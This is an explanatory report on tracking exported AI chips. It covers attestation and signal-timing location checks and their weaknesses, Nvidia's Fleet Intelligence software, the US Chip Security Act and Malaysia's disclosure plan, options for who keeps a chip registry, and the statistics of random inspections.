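Attestation lets a chip prove its identity electronically, which is much harder to fake than a sticker. Each recent Nvidia data center GPU contains a secret cryptographic key. To check a chip, the verifier sends it a fresh random number, so that the owner can't replay an old answer. The chip measures its own firmware and settings, then signs the result with its key. The verifier checks the signature against Nvidia's certificates and the measurements against a list of correct values.

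A passing attestation result shows that a particular genuine chip is switched on and that nobody has altered its configuration. It would have exposed the fake servers in the Super Micro case. Attestation places little burden on the owner if the chip supports it, but it does not show where the chip is. The same chip would pass in Malaysia or in Shanghai. Attestation also doesn't work on a chip that is switched off in a box.

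Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip could extract its key. They propose identifying GPUs by small physical differences in the hardware, a method that recognized chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried a similar approach, measuring how long each part of a rented GPU took to reach different areas of memory. The pattern hardly changed during six hours at full load, and it separated an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 perfectly. But those are different products with different numbers of processing units. A registry would need to tell apart two chips of the same model, and Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that their test does not show the method can do this.

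### Timing a signal

Attestation becomes a location check when the verifier also times the answer. A trusted server at a known address, called a landmark, sends a challenge to the chip and starts a clock. The signal can't travel faster than light, so the time until the signed reply arrives sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = ½ × reply time × signal speed

The round-trip time is halved because the signal goes out and back. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled for at most 5 milliseconds each way. Light covers about 300,000 km a second, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the landmark. Light in ordinary glass fiber is about a third slower, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km.

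| Reply time | Limit at the speed of light | Limit through fiber |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 3 milliseconds | 450 km | 300 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 26 milliseconds | 3,900 km | 2,600 km |

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be just across the border in Malaysia. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a signal would take at least 17 milliseconds to get there and back at the speed of light, or about 26 through fiber. A 10-millisecond reply therefore rules out Shenzhen. A slow reply can't show that the chip is far away, though, because a 40-millisecond reply could come from Shenzhen or from Malaysia over a slow connection.

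Several landmarks give a better answer, because the chip must be inside all of their circles. But the landmarks have to be close, because every extra millisecond, including the time the chip spends computing its signature, adds 150 km to the radius. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within about a millisecond to rule out China. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips near such borders might need a satellite signal with protection against forgery. Ordinary GPS is a poor choice. Equipment to fake its signals can cost as little as about $200, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study of signal timing from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Satellite signals also often cannot get through data center walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location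 Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Physical trackers are easier to defeat. heise online's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling* reports trackers in Dell and Super Micro servers and says that resellers in Asia reportedly remove them.

#### Tests of accuracy

Alpay and Alpay tested whether network delays to a public network of measurement devices could locate rented GPUs. For a B200, 169 devices responded. One reply was impossibly fast for the device's listed location, which was wrong, so the researchers discarded it. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of the data center the provider had named. The shortest delay was 0.79 milliseconds, which means the machine was at most 79 km from that device. The results ruled out all 11 decoy locations. The error was up to 270 km for an older V100, which was farther from the nearest usable device.

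A less favorable setup did much worse. When the researchers timed signals from a machine in Sofia to 30 distant reference points, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. The results ruled out nine faraway cities but not Reykjavik.

The B200 test is good evidence of what signal timing can achieve when landmarks are close and the operator is honest. It is weaker evidence of security, because the host computer answered the timed signals and the GPU's identity was measured separately. A dishonest operator might have used a decoy computer at the promised address to answer the signals. If each timed reply carries the chip's own signature, a decoy can answer in time only if somebody has extracted the chip's key.

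Work on that combined version is at an earlier stage. Avellar and Grunewald say researchers have built a rudimentary prototype on H100s. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, quotes Nvidia as saying software-based checks are "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia privately demonstrated its own version in 2025, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025). This optional feature estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia-run servers. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* says the feature can indicate which country a chip is in.

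#### Ways to cheat

IAPS and Avellar and Grunewald warn that an operator could use "dark fiber", private cable without the congestion and detours of the public internet, to make a chip seem closer than it is. This would work against a system that estimates distance from typical internet delays, but not against one that calculates the farthest a signal could travel at the speed of light. Because a microwave link can be faster than glass fiber, it is safer to use the speed of light in a vacuum, which puts the chip within 1,500 km for a 10-millisecond round trip.

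An attacker who controls a landmark can falsify the response times directly. A chip owner can also refuse to answer. A missing reply is informative only if someone knows the chip should be online, which is one reason IAPS would combine timing with a registry. Even then, timing can't locate chips in transit or storage, and a smuggler could move the servers before switching them on. If each chip had to send its first reply within a set time after delivery, chips still in their boxes after the deadline would trigger a warning.

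The cost of checking chips' locations is modest. IAPS estimated that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimated that firmware development would cost less than $1 million, and that the landmark network would add $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The $12.5 million figure is about a hundredth of one percent of Nvidia's quarterly data center revenue. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require some form of location check on exported AI chips.

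### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that reports on chips after the sale, though it markets it as a maintenance tool. In December 2025, the company described an optional service to help data center operators spot overheating and failing parts. The service, called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026 and is free.

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent monitors each GPU's power use, temperature, speed, memory and errors, plus the server's processors, disks, network and drivers (Nvidia, 2026). It only reads data and can't change or switch off the chip. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, so customers can check what it collects. The agent sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, where the customer sees the fleet on a dashboard. The service keeps data for 365 days unless the customer changes the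 setting, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*.

Fleet Intelligence supports three generations of data center chips: Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It runs attestation daily or on request, but only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For an H100, the customer sees what the server's software reports, without cryptographic proof. Intel lists the H100 among the GPUs its own attestation service supports, so the hardware is capable of attestation.

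The dashboard's location data shows only where the operator says a machine is, which is less than the publicity suggests. The dashboard groups machines into "compute zones", such as a data center or a country. Nvidia's *Inventory*, a page of the product's documentation, explains that the operator's agent supplies the zone and that a machine without one appears as "Unassigned". Nvidia's *Usage* lists the zone as an optional setting that the operator can overwrite or clear. The timing feature that Nvidia demonstrated could test the reported location, but neither page describes a timing check.

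#### Who receives the data

Press accounts conflict on what Nvidia can see. Jacobs writes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia can see whether its chips appear in forbidden regions, but Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer.

According to Nvidia's own pages, when a customer enrolls a machine, the software agent sends the machine's data, including its zone if the operator has entered one, to servers that Nvidia runs. But enrollment is optional, and the agent can save its data to local files or send it to another system. One command unenrolls a machine and stops the export. Some customers can therefore use the software without Nvidia learning where their chips are.

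Nvidia may have a second clue to a chip's location. Under its terms for attestation services, Nvidia may collect IP addresses and the certificates that identify individual GPUs, though an IP address is only weak evidence of location. The listed purposes are providing the service, security, debugging and troubleshooting, with no mention of export enforcement. BIS doesn't automatically receive any of this data. Customers use the tool to answer BIS when it audits them.

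#### How many chips it covers

Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* points out that Nvidia published no total to compare with the 100,000 or more GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers, so nobody outside the company can calculate the exact share. The rack price in Megaspeed's contract approvals, about $49,000 per GPU, allows a rough estimate. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data center products in the quarter that ended in October 2026, or about 2.2 million GPUs at that price. The number of GPUs the tool covers is therefore roughly 5 percent of one quarter's sales.

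That share is probably too low, since some of the revenue came from networking and other equipment. If half did, the share would be about 9 percent. Coverage would be a far smaller share of all the chips Nvidia has ever sold. Nvidia's own cloud service runs "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs, and Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports would amount to about 95,000 GPUs at the same price.

### The requirement of 30 November 2026

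Nvidia first required cloud providers in Southeast Asia to enroll in its Fleet Intelligence tool if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings Nvidia's endorsement and better access to scarce chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, the stated purpose is to let customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customer sites.

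TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia's announcement gave no start date and did not say how the company would check locations. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties. If Nvidia relied on operators to report their own locations, the tool would be convenient for keeping an inventory but would do little to catch a dishonest operator.

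Focusing on neoclouds makes sense after Megaspeed, but the requirement doesn't cover dealers, ordinary companies that buy servers, or chips that a neocloud never installs. Nvidia could address the uninstalled chips by comparing its shipping records with the enrolled machines and asking about any chip that hasn't appeared within, say, 90 days of delivery. This would require server makers to tell Nvidia which chips went to which neocloud.

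### AMD, Google and the server makers

Nvidia seems to be the only chipmaker that requires buyers to accept such software as a condition of sale. Avellar and Grunewald write that AMD, like Nvidia, could update its firmware for signal timing and run landmark servers, which suggests that AMD's version is still a proposal. An AMD chip with a TPP above the H100's can therefore be exported with less follow-up than an Nvidia chip, apart from the checks that US export rules require of every seller.

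Google needs such software less because it mostly rents out its TPUs from data centers it controls. It knows where those chips are, as any data center operator would. TPUs in other companies' buildings would raise the same problems as Nvidia's chips.

The server makers have sales records like those that Gigabyte searched for the Shanghai rack, but these stop at the first buyer.

### Knowing where a chip is and knowing who uses it

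A perfect location check would not affect a Chinese company that rents GPUs in Malaysia. Trading Center describes a hypothetical operator that rents out a server to an approved customer and later gives a different customer access. The server never moves, so every location check returns the same result. Fleet Intelligence can show that a GPU was busy all night, but the listed data doesn't include the tenant's name.

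The operator's billing records do include it. Ansari considers such records ready for use in oversight and also describes software that estimates what tenants are doing. In one set of experiments, classifiers using signals such as power use and network traffic identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy. Those tests assumed cooperative conditions, and a tenant could try to hide its training by imitating other work. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much capacity a cloud company provides to each customer, which would require access to the company's records.

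Nvidia has advised its neocloud customers to keep Chinese clients to 49 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. The figure probably comes from the 50 percent line in BIS's new reading of the 2023 rule. Following the advice offers little protection under the November rule, whose limit is a fixed amount. A neocloud with 10,000 H100s could follow the advice and still rent 4,900 of them to one Chinese company, more than six times the number that triggers the license requirement.

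## Which governments are setting up chip records, and who should run them?

The United States and Malaysia are preparing laws that would create government records of AI chips. American officials would track exported chips from the seller onward, while Malaysian officials would count chips at data centers. No other government appears to have announced a similar plan.

### The Chip Security Act

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act*, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, is mainly about location checks. Only a few lines deal with record-keeping, and they would let the Commerce Department check who owns an exported chip and where it is, and keep a record that includes "the location and current end-user" of each covered product.

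The bill uses the word "may," so the Secretary of Commerce decides whether to keep the record. It sets no deadline for starting the record and doesn't list what else an entry should contain. Keeping the record "current" would be ambitious, because an entry would have to change whenever the chips passed to somebody else. But export papers normally list the data center operator as the end user, so a Chinese company that rents the chips might never appear.

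The 2025 bill would have let Commerce demand information for the record only from companies holding an export license or similar authorization. That would have left out much of the trade, since most sales to Europe need no license and most sales to Malaysia needed none until November 2026.

Representative Bill Huizenga offered a much broader version in June 2026, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would let Commerce question anyone who helps to design, make, sell, guard, oversee, distribute or export a covered chip bound for a foreign country, or to transfer it under a license. Officials could question Nvidia, TSMC or a distributor such as TD Synnex without first granting the company a license.

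The list is weakest at the end of the supply chain. It does not mention owners or operators, even though the operator is the company most likely to know where the chips are now. A neocloud in Malaysia would be covered only if its work counts as "physical security" or "oversight", and it could argue that chips it installed last year are no longer "being exported".

| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
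|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring checks on chips | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Acceptable checks | Location verification | Site audits, certified stock counts, timed signals or other methods |
| Who must supply data for the record | License holders | Anyone in the listed roles, licensed or not |
| Reports of suspected diversion | Commerce must require them from license holders | Commerce may require them |
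| Waiver | None | Yes, with 30 days' notice to Congress |

The checks became looser as the power to collect information grew. By July 2025, a House Rules Committee draft accepted on-site audits and certifications by American companies as checks. That helps large American cloud companies, which could certify their own foreign data centers without installing tracking software. The amendment also covers more hardware. The 2025 bill does not name export category 5A992.z, which includes a typical H100 server, but the 2026 text includes "related" categories ending in ".z".

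#### What the record would leave out

The amendment does not direct Commerce to apply its requirements to chips inside the United States. ALX Solutions, the California company in the 2025 smuggling case, bought more than 200 H100s from Super Micro, and this domestic sale would not have needed an entry in the record. If ALX then exported the chips under false papers, as prosecutors allege, the first entry would have been based on those papers.

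The amendment also does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a set area) or any physical change to the hardware. The 2025 bill, by contrast, would have had officials study ways to alter how illegally acquired chips work. Without such measures, the record could help an investigator find a diverted chip but not disable it.

Commerce could waive the requirements only after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments. It would also have to find that the checks place an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that existing export powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the rules. The waiver therefore seems intended to address the fear that foreign buyers will switch to untracked Chinese chips. To support a waiver, Commerce would have to include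 a quantitative analysis in its notice to Congress.

The Semiconductor Industry Association still strongly opposes the bill. In *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, the association calls the proposed security features costly and unproven and warns that they could undermine global trust in American chips. GeoComply, which sells location checks, supports the bill and would probably gain customers from it.

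The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates the cost to government at ten extra employees and $12 million up to 2031, which may be too low. The estimate covers writing regulations, processing licenses, finding unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress, but does not list running a record of every exported chip. The budget office also expects unlicensed companies to have the information Commerce asks for readily available. That is reasonable for serial numbers and first buyers, as Gigabyte showed when it traced the Shanghai rack. But it is optimistic for current end users, since Nvidia has to estimate even which countries some of its end customers are in.

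### The bill's position on 5 December 2026

The Chip Security Act is not law, and Congress has not published the final text. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to the conservative think tank American Compass. Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. The House passed its version of the defense act in July on a mainly party-line vote while the Senate's was stalled, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). That month, senior senators added the chip bill to the Senate's package of agreed changes, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Sen. Jim Banks's office.

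The last person who had to agree was Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. According to the reporter Maggie Eastland, he approved including the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills on 3 December, shortly before Jensen Huang testified to his committee. Her unnamed sources said the bills had changed very little. She describes the requirement as a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism, which is closer to Huizenga's amendment than to the 2025 bill. The text has not yet appeared, so it is unclear whether the duty to supply information still applies to anyone other than license holders.

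The defense act could still stall. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that Senate leaders may combine the act with a government funding bill due by 11 December, and that Majority Leader John Thune hoped to release the text over the weekend of 5 December. Some Democrats want the package to cut off money for the war with Iran. *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* (Yeni Safak) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still pressing Congress to approve the defense budget on 5 December, while twelve senators objected to provisions on military cooperation with Israel.

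A veto over the chip provisions looks unlikely. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that President Trump will have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wants its military funding. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing. Scott's approval probably raises that chance, but inclusion in the draft doesn't guarantee passage. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that removed another chip bill from the defense act, and a House Rules Committee (2025) draft to add the Chip Security Act that year also failed.

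If the act keeps Huizenga's timetable and the president signs it around 20 December, Commerce would have to send Congress a report by mid-July 2027, propose a rule by mid-September and issue a final rule by December. The department could start the record sooner, because it doesn't have to wait for those dates, but it wouldn't have enough data until it told companies what to send.

### Malaysia's disclosure plan

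Malaysia's government knew that chips were arriving but not who had them, so it plans to collect that information from data centers. On 12 November 2026, Johari Abdul Ghani, the investment, trade and industry minister, said that a law would make data centers disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). He also wants to know who operates each center, which large cloud companies are behind it and where it is. Malaysia has approved 117 data center projects, 55 of which have begun operating.

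The record would cover only GPUs subject to US export controls. Johari's ministry does not yet have details of the operators' Chinese customers but plans to collect those details under the new rules, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The Digital Ministry expects to bring a data center bill to Parliament in 2027, so a working record may not arrive before the American one.

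Johari did not say whether operators would have to give chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect sites. Without serial numbers, an inspector could find only 4,000 GPUs at a data center recorded as importing 5,000, but nobody could use the record to trace a rack that turned up in Shanghai.

Electricity data can help identify a site that has declared thousands of GPUs but uses almost no power, and it might have drawn attention to the boxed servers at Megaspeed. It is less useful for detecting smaller numbers of missing chips. If a smuggler removed 500 H100s from a data center that draws 50 megawatts, the missing chips, at 700 watts each, would have used 0.35 megawatts. That is 0.7 percent of the total, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary change in workload.

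Chips in shared buildings are harder to register. Some parties rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported GPUs and later re-exported them, according to Johari. The company that owns the building may know little about its tenants' machines. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data center in Johor. If so, YTL, Speedmatrix and Alibaba would each hold part of the information needed for a registry entry, and Malaysian officials would have to decide which company must declare the chips. Most operators have also signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, according to an analyst at MBSB Research, a Malaysian firm.

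#### The request for Nvidia's customer list

On 1 December Johari told Malaysia's Parliament that he had asked Washington for a list of companies importing Nvidia's AI chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Officials there want the names so they can open records on the buyers and check whether the chips later leave the country.

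Malaysia may already have some of the data a chip registry would need. Bloomberg used Malaysian trade records to count Megaspeed's imports, so someone had declared at least those shipments. The ministry may not have access to the customs files, or the declarations may describe AI servers too vaguely to search. Either way, a government can collect the data for a registry without its officials being able to use it.

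The US government may not have a complete list of chip buyers either. License files should list the buyers of new shipments since 19 November 2026, but most earlier sales needed no license. To trace those sales, officials would have to ask Nvidia and the server makers, who could mostly identify only their direct customers.

Malaysia also has trouble acting on what it learns. According to the digital minister, cited in The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), requirements on the export and transshipment of American AI chips have been in place since July 2025. Yet Johari says the Digital Ministry is still reviewing whether existing laws can be used against re-exports of restricted GPUs. A Malaysian official who found that a rack had left for Shenzhen might therefore be unsure which offense to charge.

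Malaysia has a lot to lose if its disclosure rules are too strict or too lax. Strict disclosure could slow data center projects, but so could a loss of American trust. Data centers made up 35 percent of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, and CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the industry has attracted nearly $100 billion since 2021.

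### Singapore, Taiwan, the European Union and China

Other governments keep useful records for other purposes. Singapore has relied on its police, who joined American agents in inspecting Megaspeed. Taiwan has prosecuted alleged smugglers, and its export files may be a better source, because Gigabyte says it had the necessary permits for the Shanghai rack. If Taiwan issued those permits, its authorities could look up the Malaysian buyer, which Gigabyte has not named publicly.

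Since 2024 the European Union has required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use, but not their chip counts, to a European database. About 700 H100s are enough to reach 500 kilowatts, and 700 is close to the number at which renting chips to Chinese companies now requires a US license. The EU therefore already has a partial list of sites worth asking about their chips.

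China's closest equivalent to a chip registry is the credit registry in which lenders list servers that borrowers have pledged as collateral. The Chinese government has little reason to share it, since Chinese companies wanted to buy the foreign chips that Americans most want to find there.

### Who should keep the record?

The keeper has to get the data, act on it and persuade others that it will do both fairly.

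| Keeper | Access to data | Enforcement power | Trust | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Own sales, plus reports from customers' software | Can stop supply | Customers may dislike reporting to a supplier | Earn money from the sales they should question |
| National agency | Can compel companies under its own law | Fines, blacklists, prosecution | Weak abroad | Also approves exports and answers to politicians |
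| Group of allied governments | Factory, customs and site records | Each member's own laws | Better among members | Members compete for data centers |
| International body | What members declare or let it inspect | Depends on members | Possibly acceptable to rivals | Members can obstruct findings against themselves |

#### Chipmakers

A chipmaker could start keeping records soonest. Nvidia announced mandatory tracking software for foreign neoclouds without waiting for Congress, whereas Commerce would have a year after enactment to finish its rule. Nvidia can also put pressure on customers that refuse, because it controls the supply of scarce chips.

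If chipmakers ran the registries, each could cover only its own products, and a customer with Nvidia and AMD chips would report to both. Nvidia also runs a cloud service, so some neoclouds would be reporting their chip holdings to a competitor.

The Megaspeed case is the main reason not to rely only on chipmakers' own records. Nvidia kept its ban on Megaspeed internal and reportedly undercounted its sales to the company when it disclosed them to the government. A chipmaker has little reason to look hard for facts that would force it to turn away a large customer, and its competitors and customers can't check its list.

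#### A national agency

Unlike a chipmaker, a government agency can fine a dealer, demand bank records through prosecutors and compare reports from competing companies. BIS also has the license files, so it is the obvious choice if one agency has to hold the American record.

BIS's capacity to run a chip registry is less certain. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, argues that BIS can't keep up with smuggling at its present scale. Ten more employees would not help much. Nvidia alone may sell around two million data center GPUs a quarter, so BIS would have to automate the record and reserve its staff for discrepancies.

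Commerce's independence is a bigger worry than its staffing. The department also licenses chip sales to China and, under Huizenga's text, is responsible for protecting American technology leadership. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to records a House committee chairman released in November, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. None had shipped by then. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on Megaspeed. The department says it followed proper procedure.

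A record would have limited value if Commerce's leaders could block investigations of what it revealed. Congress could reduce this risk by giving an inspector general direct access to the data and requiring Commerce to report how many discrepancies it found and how many it closed without action. Huizenga's text requires reports on how well the chip checks work, but not on what officials did with the record.

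#### Allied governments

Allied governments could see more of a chip's route together than any of them could alone. For the Shanghai rack, Taiwan could have supplied the shipment record, Malaysia the import declaration, and the United States any license or suspicions about the buyer. A shared serial number would have let an official in any of the three countries ask whether the rack was still in Malaysia.

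Partners would want something in return for this information. Johari, for example, has made a fairly modest request to Washington for names that would help him enforce American restrictions. An arrangement in which Malaysia reported every GPU while Washington shared nothing would be hard to defend in the Malaysian Parliament. The American bill contains a possible reward, because it would require Commerce to consider recommending looser export controls for chips with security checks. A country with a reliable record could receive larger shipments or faster licenses.

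The members would still have different interests. A government that counts chips strictly may lose a data center to a neighbor that doesn't, and some governments may resent American officials seeing their companies' chip inventories. Convergence Analysis predicted such objections in 2024. Washington could try to overcome them by pressure, as another bill in the defense package would have it do with chipmaking equipment. According to Eastland, that bill would have US officials negotiate with allies for a time and then impose controls on foreign companies anyway. Pressure might get data from allies, but it is less likely to get honest inspections.

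For export control, the most workable arrangement is probably a national record based on chipmakers' shipment lists, with governments such as Malaysia's checking the sites. BIS can question a seller in California, but it needs local permission to inspect a server room in Johor.

#### An international body

The international proposals of 2025 are meant for AI treaties between governments that distrust one another, not for export control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would track chips to limit AI training. All of these plans need to include governments that the US government would never trust with its export files.

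Unlike BIS, an international body could be neutral, with inspectors from several countries and a list that no member controls. It would have to count American chips too, because otherwise China couldn't use it to check whether the United States was keeping to the agreement. The Chip Security Act couldn't serve as the American part of the registry, because its requirements don't cover chips inside the United States.

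The body would also depend on its members for nearly everything. If China refused an inspection, the staff could report the refusal, but the member governments would have to decide whether to impose a penalty, and China might have a vote.

### Would a rival state join?

A government might join an agreement because it fears what its rival will build and wants evidence that the rival has stopped. Aarne and Petrie use game theory to argue that such an agreement could be stable under reasonable assumptions about what states want and how great the risk of catastrophe is.

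Suppose a government values winning an AI race at 10 points and a catastrophe at minus 100. A secret cluster gives it a 50 percent chance of winning, worth 5 points on average, but also adds some risk of catastrophe. Without a registry, the government expects to gain from building the cluster as long as it thinks the added risk is below 5 percent. Now suppose inspectors with a registry would catch the cluster half the time before it was useful, and the government would lose 5 points if caught. The average gain would be half of 5 minus half of 5, or zero, before counting the risk of catastrophe, so the government would no longer expect to gain from building it.

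The result depends on the penalty, because without one, cheating is worthwhile under exactly the same conditions as before. The natural penalty would be to cut off the cheater's chips, but Washington is already doing this to China. Another measure in the defense package, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and Nvidia has stopped selling its licensed H200s there. Tighter export controls therefore leave fewer chips to offer China for joining a registry, and fewer to withhold if it cheated.

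China also has reasons to see tracking as a threat. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and pointed to American calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Given that suspicion, China is unlikely to accept a registry that relies on an American company's software.

It might accept a narrower exchange, where each side declared its largest data centers and let foreign inspectors count the chips there, including Chinese-made ones. That would miss small and secret sites, but each government would learn something it wants to know without having to trust the other's chipmakers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes much further and concedes that the political will for its plan does not yet exist.

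## Would a registry reveal diverted chips?

A registry contains only what people report to it, so someone has to check the entries against the machines to find diverted chips. A company that has sold 500 servers to a buyer in Shenzhen can keep reporting that all 500 are at its data center in Kuala Lumpur, and its entries will look the same as an honest company's.

An inspector can pick a serial number from the registry and ask the owner to produce that chip. If the owner can't, it has lost, sold, scrapped or replaced the chip without reporting it. An investigator can also start with a chip and look it up in the registry, which catches chips that nobody registered or that turn up far from their declared address. Bloomberg did this with the Shanghai rack, but only because the serial number appeared in a loan file. Governments can schedule checks that start from the registry, but they can't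 randomly sample chips that aren't in it.

### The sampling formula

Suppose a share f of the listed chips is missing. A chip picked at random has a probability of 1 − f of being where it should be. If an inspector picks n chips, the chance that all of them are in place is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one gap is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5 percent of the chips are missing, an inspector who checks 59 at random has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95^59) of discovering that at least one is missing. If only 1 percent are missing, the inspector needs 299 checks for the same confidence.

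| Share of chips missing | Chance that 59 checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

A quick way to estimate the last column is to divide three by the missing share.

The formula doesn't include fleet size because each pick has the same chance of finding a gap whether the list has a thousand entries or a million. It does assume an inspector could pick the same chip twice. Correcting for that raises the chance of success with 59 checks from 95.2 to 95.6 percent in a fleet of 1,000 and makes almost no difference in a fleet of a million.

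An inspector looking for a fixed number of missing chips needs to check more chips in a larger fleet. Ten thousand missing chips are 1 percent of a fleet of 1 million but 0.1 percent of a fleet of 10 million, so finding one takes ten times as many checks in the larger fleet.

The formula also assumes that every chip on the list is equally likely to be checked. Inspectors who visit sites are much less likely to find a gap with the same number of checks, because chips tend to go missing in groups. If ten of 1,000 equally sized data centers have sold all their chips, checking 300 chips drawn at random from the whole list gives a 95 percent chance of finding a gap. If inspectors instead visit 30 randomly chosen data centers and check ten chips at each, they have only a 26 percent chance of visiting one of the empty sites.

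Owners can also undermine random selection, for example by steering an inspector toward the racks that are still full. Advance notice gives them time to borrow machines, and BIS normally notifies the foreign government or the company before a check.

### Two inspection plans

CNAS used this formula in its 2023 registry proposal. It estimated that a million controlled chips were then outside the United States, and calculated that 229 checks would give a 90 percent chance of noticing if smugglers had taken 10,000 of them. Repeating the checks every six months would take about 460 a year, which CNAS rounded up to 500, or one chip in every 2,000. A stock of 10 million chips would require about 5,000 checks a year.

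BIS would draw serial numbers every two weeks, and owners would mail the chips to one of 30 American trade offices. Staff there would spend less than ten minutes on each chip, checking its serial number and looking for signs of tampering. If an owner failed to send a chip, BIS could investigate, visit the site or temporarily bar the owner from buying more.

The plan would need 33 staff. CNAS estimated that salaries would cost $9.9 million a year, equipment and spare chips another $0.9 million, and each inspection $200. Because most of the cost is fixed, the total would rise only from about $10.9 million a year for 500 inspections to $11.8 million for 5,000.

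CNAS chose 10,000 chips because a leading AI developer needs a cluster of about that size. But the same paper says that smuggling should ideally stay in the tens or hundreds of chips a year, and random checks could not confirm that it had. BIS would need about 300,000 checks to have a 95 percent chance of detecting 100 missing chips among 10 million. Under CNAS's plan, BIS could confirm that nobody had emptied several large data centers, but it would probably miss a steady trade in single servers.

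Shavit wanted inspectors to catch a forbidden training run rather than a missing chip. They would check each sampled chip's serial number and the traces of its work, and would need to find only one chip that took part in the run.

Inspectors would have to check many chips because a training run can use a small share of the world's supply. Shavit assumed 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. A training run of 10^25 operations would then need only about 1,300 of them for 30 days. To have a 90 percent chance of catching it within a month, inspectors would have to examine about 19,000 chips every 30 days, or 232,000 a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, the job would take 232 people. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

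Larger runs are much easier to catch because they use more chips. Shavit estimated that, among 10 million chips as fast as the H100, catching a run of roughly 10^25 operations would take about 77,000 checks a year, while catching a run 13 times larger would take about 6,000.

### What BIS can check now

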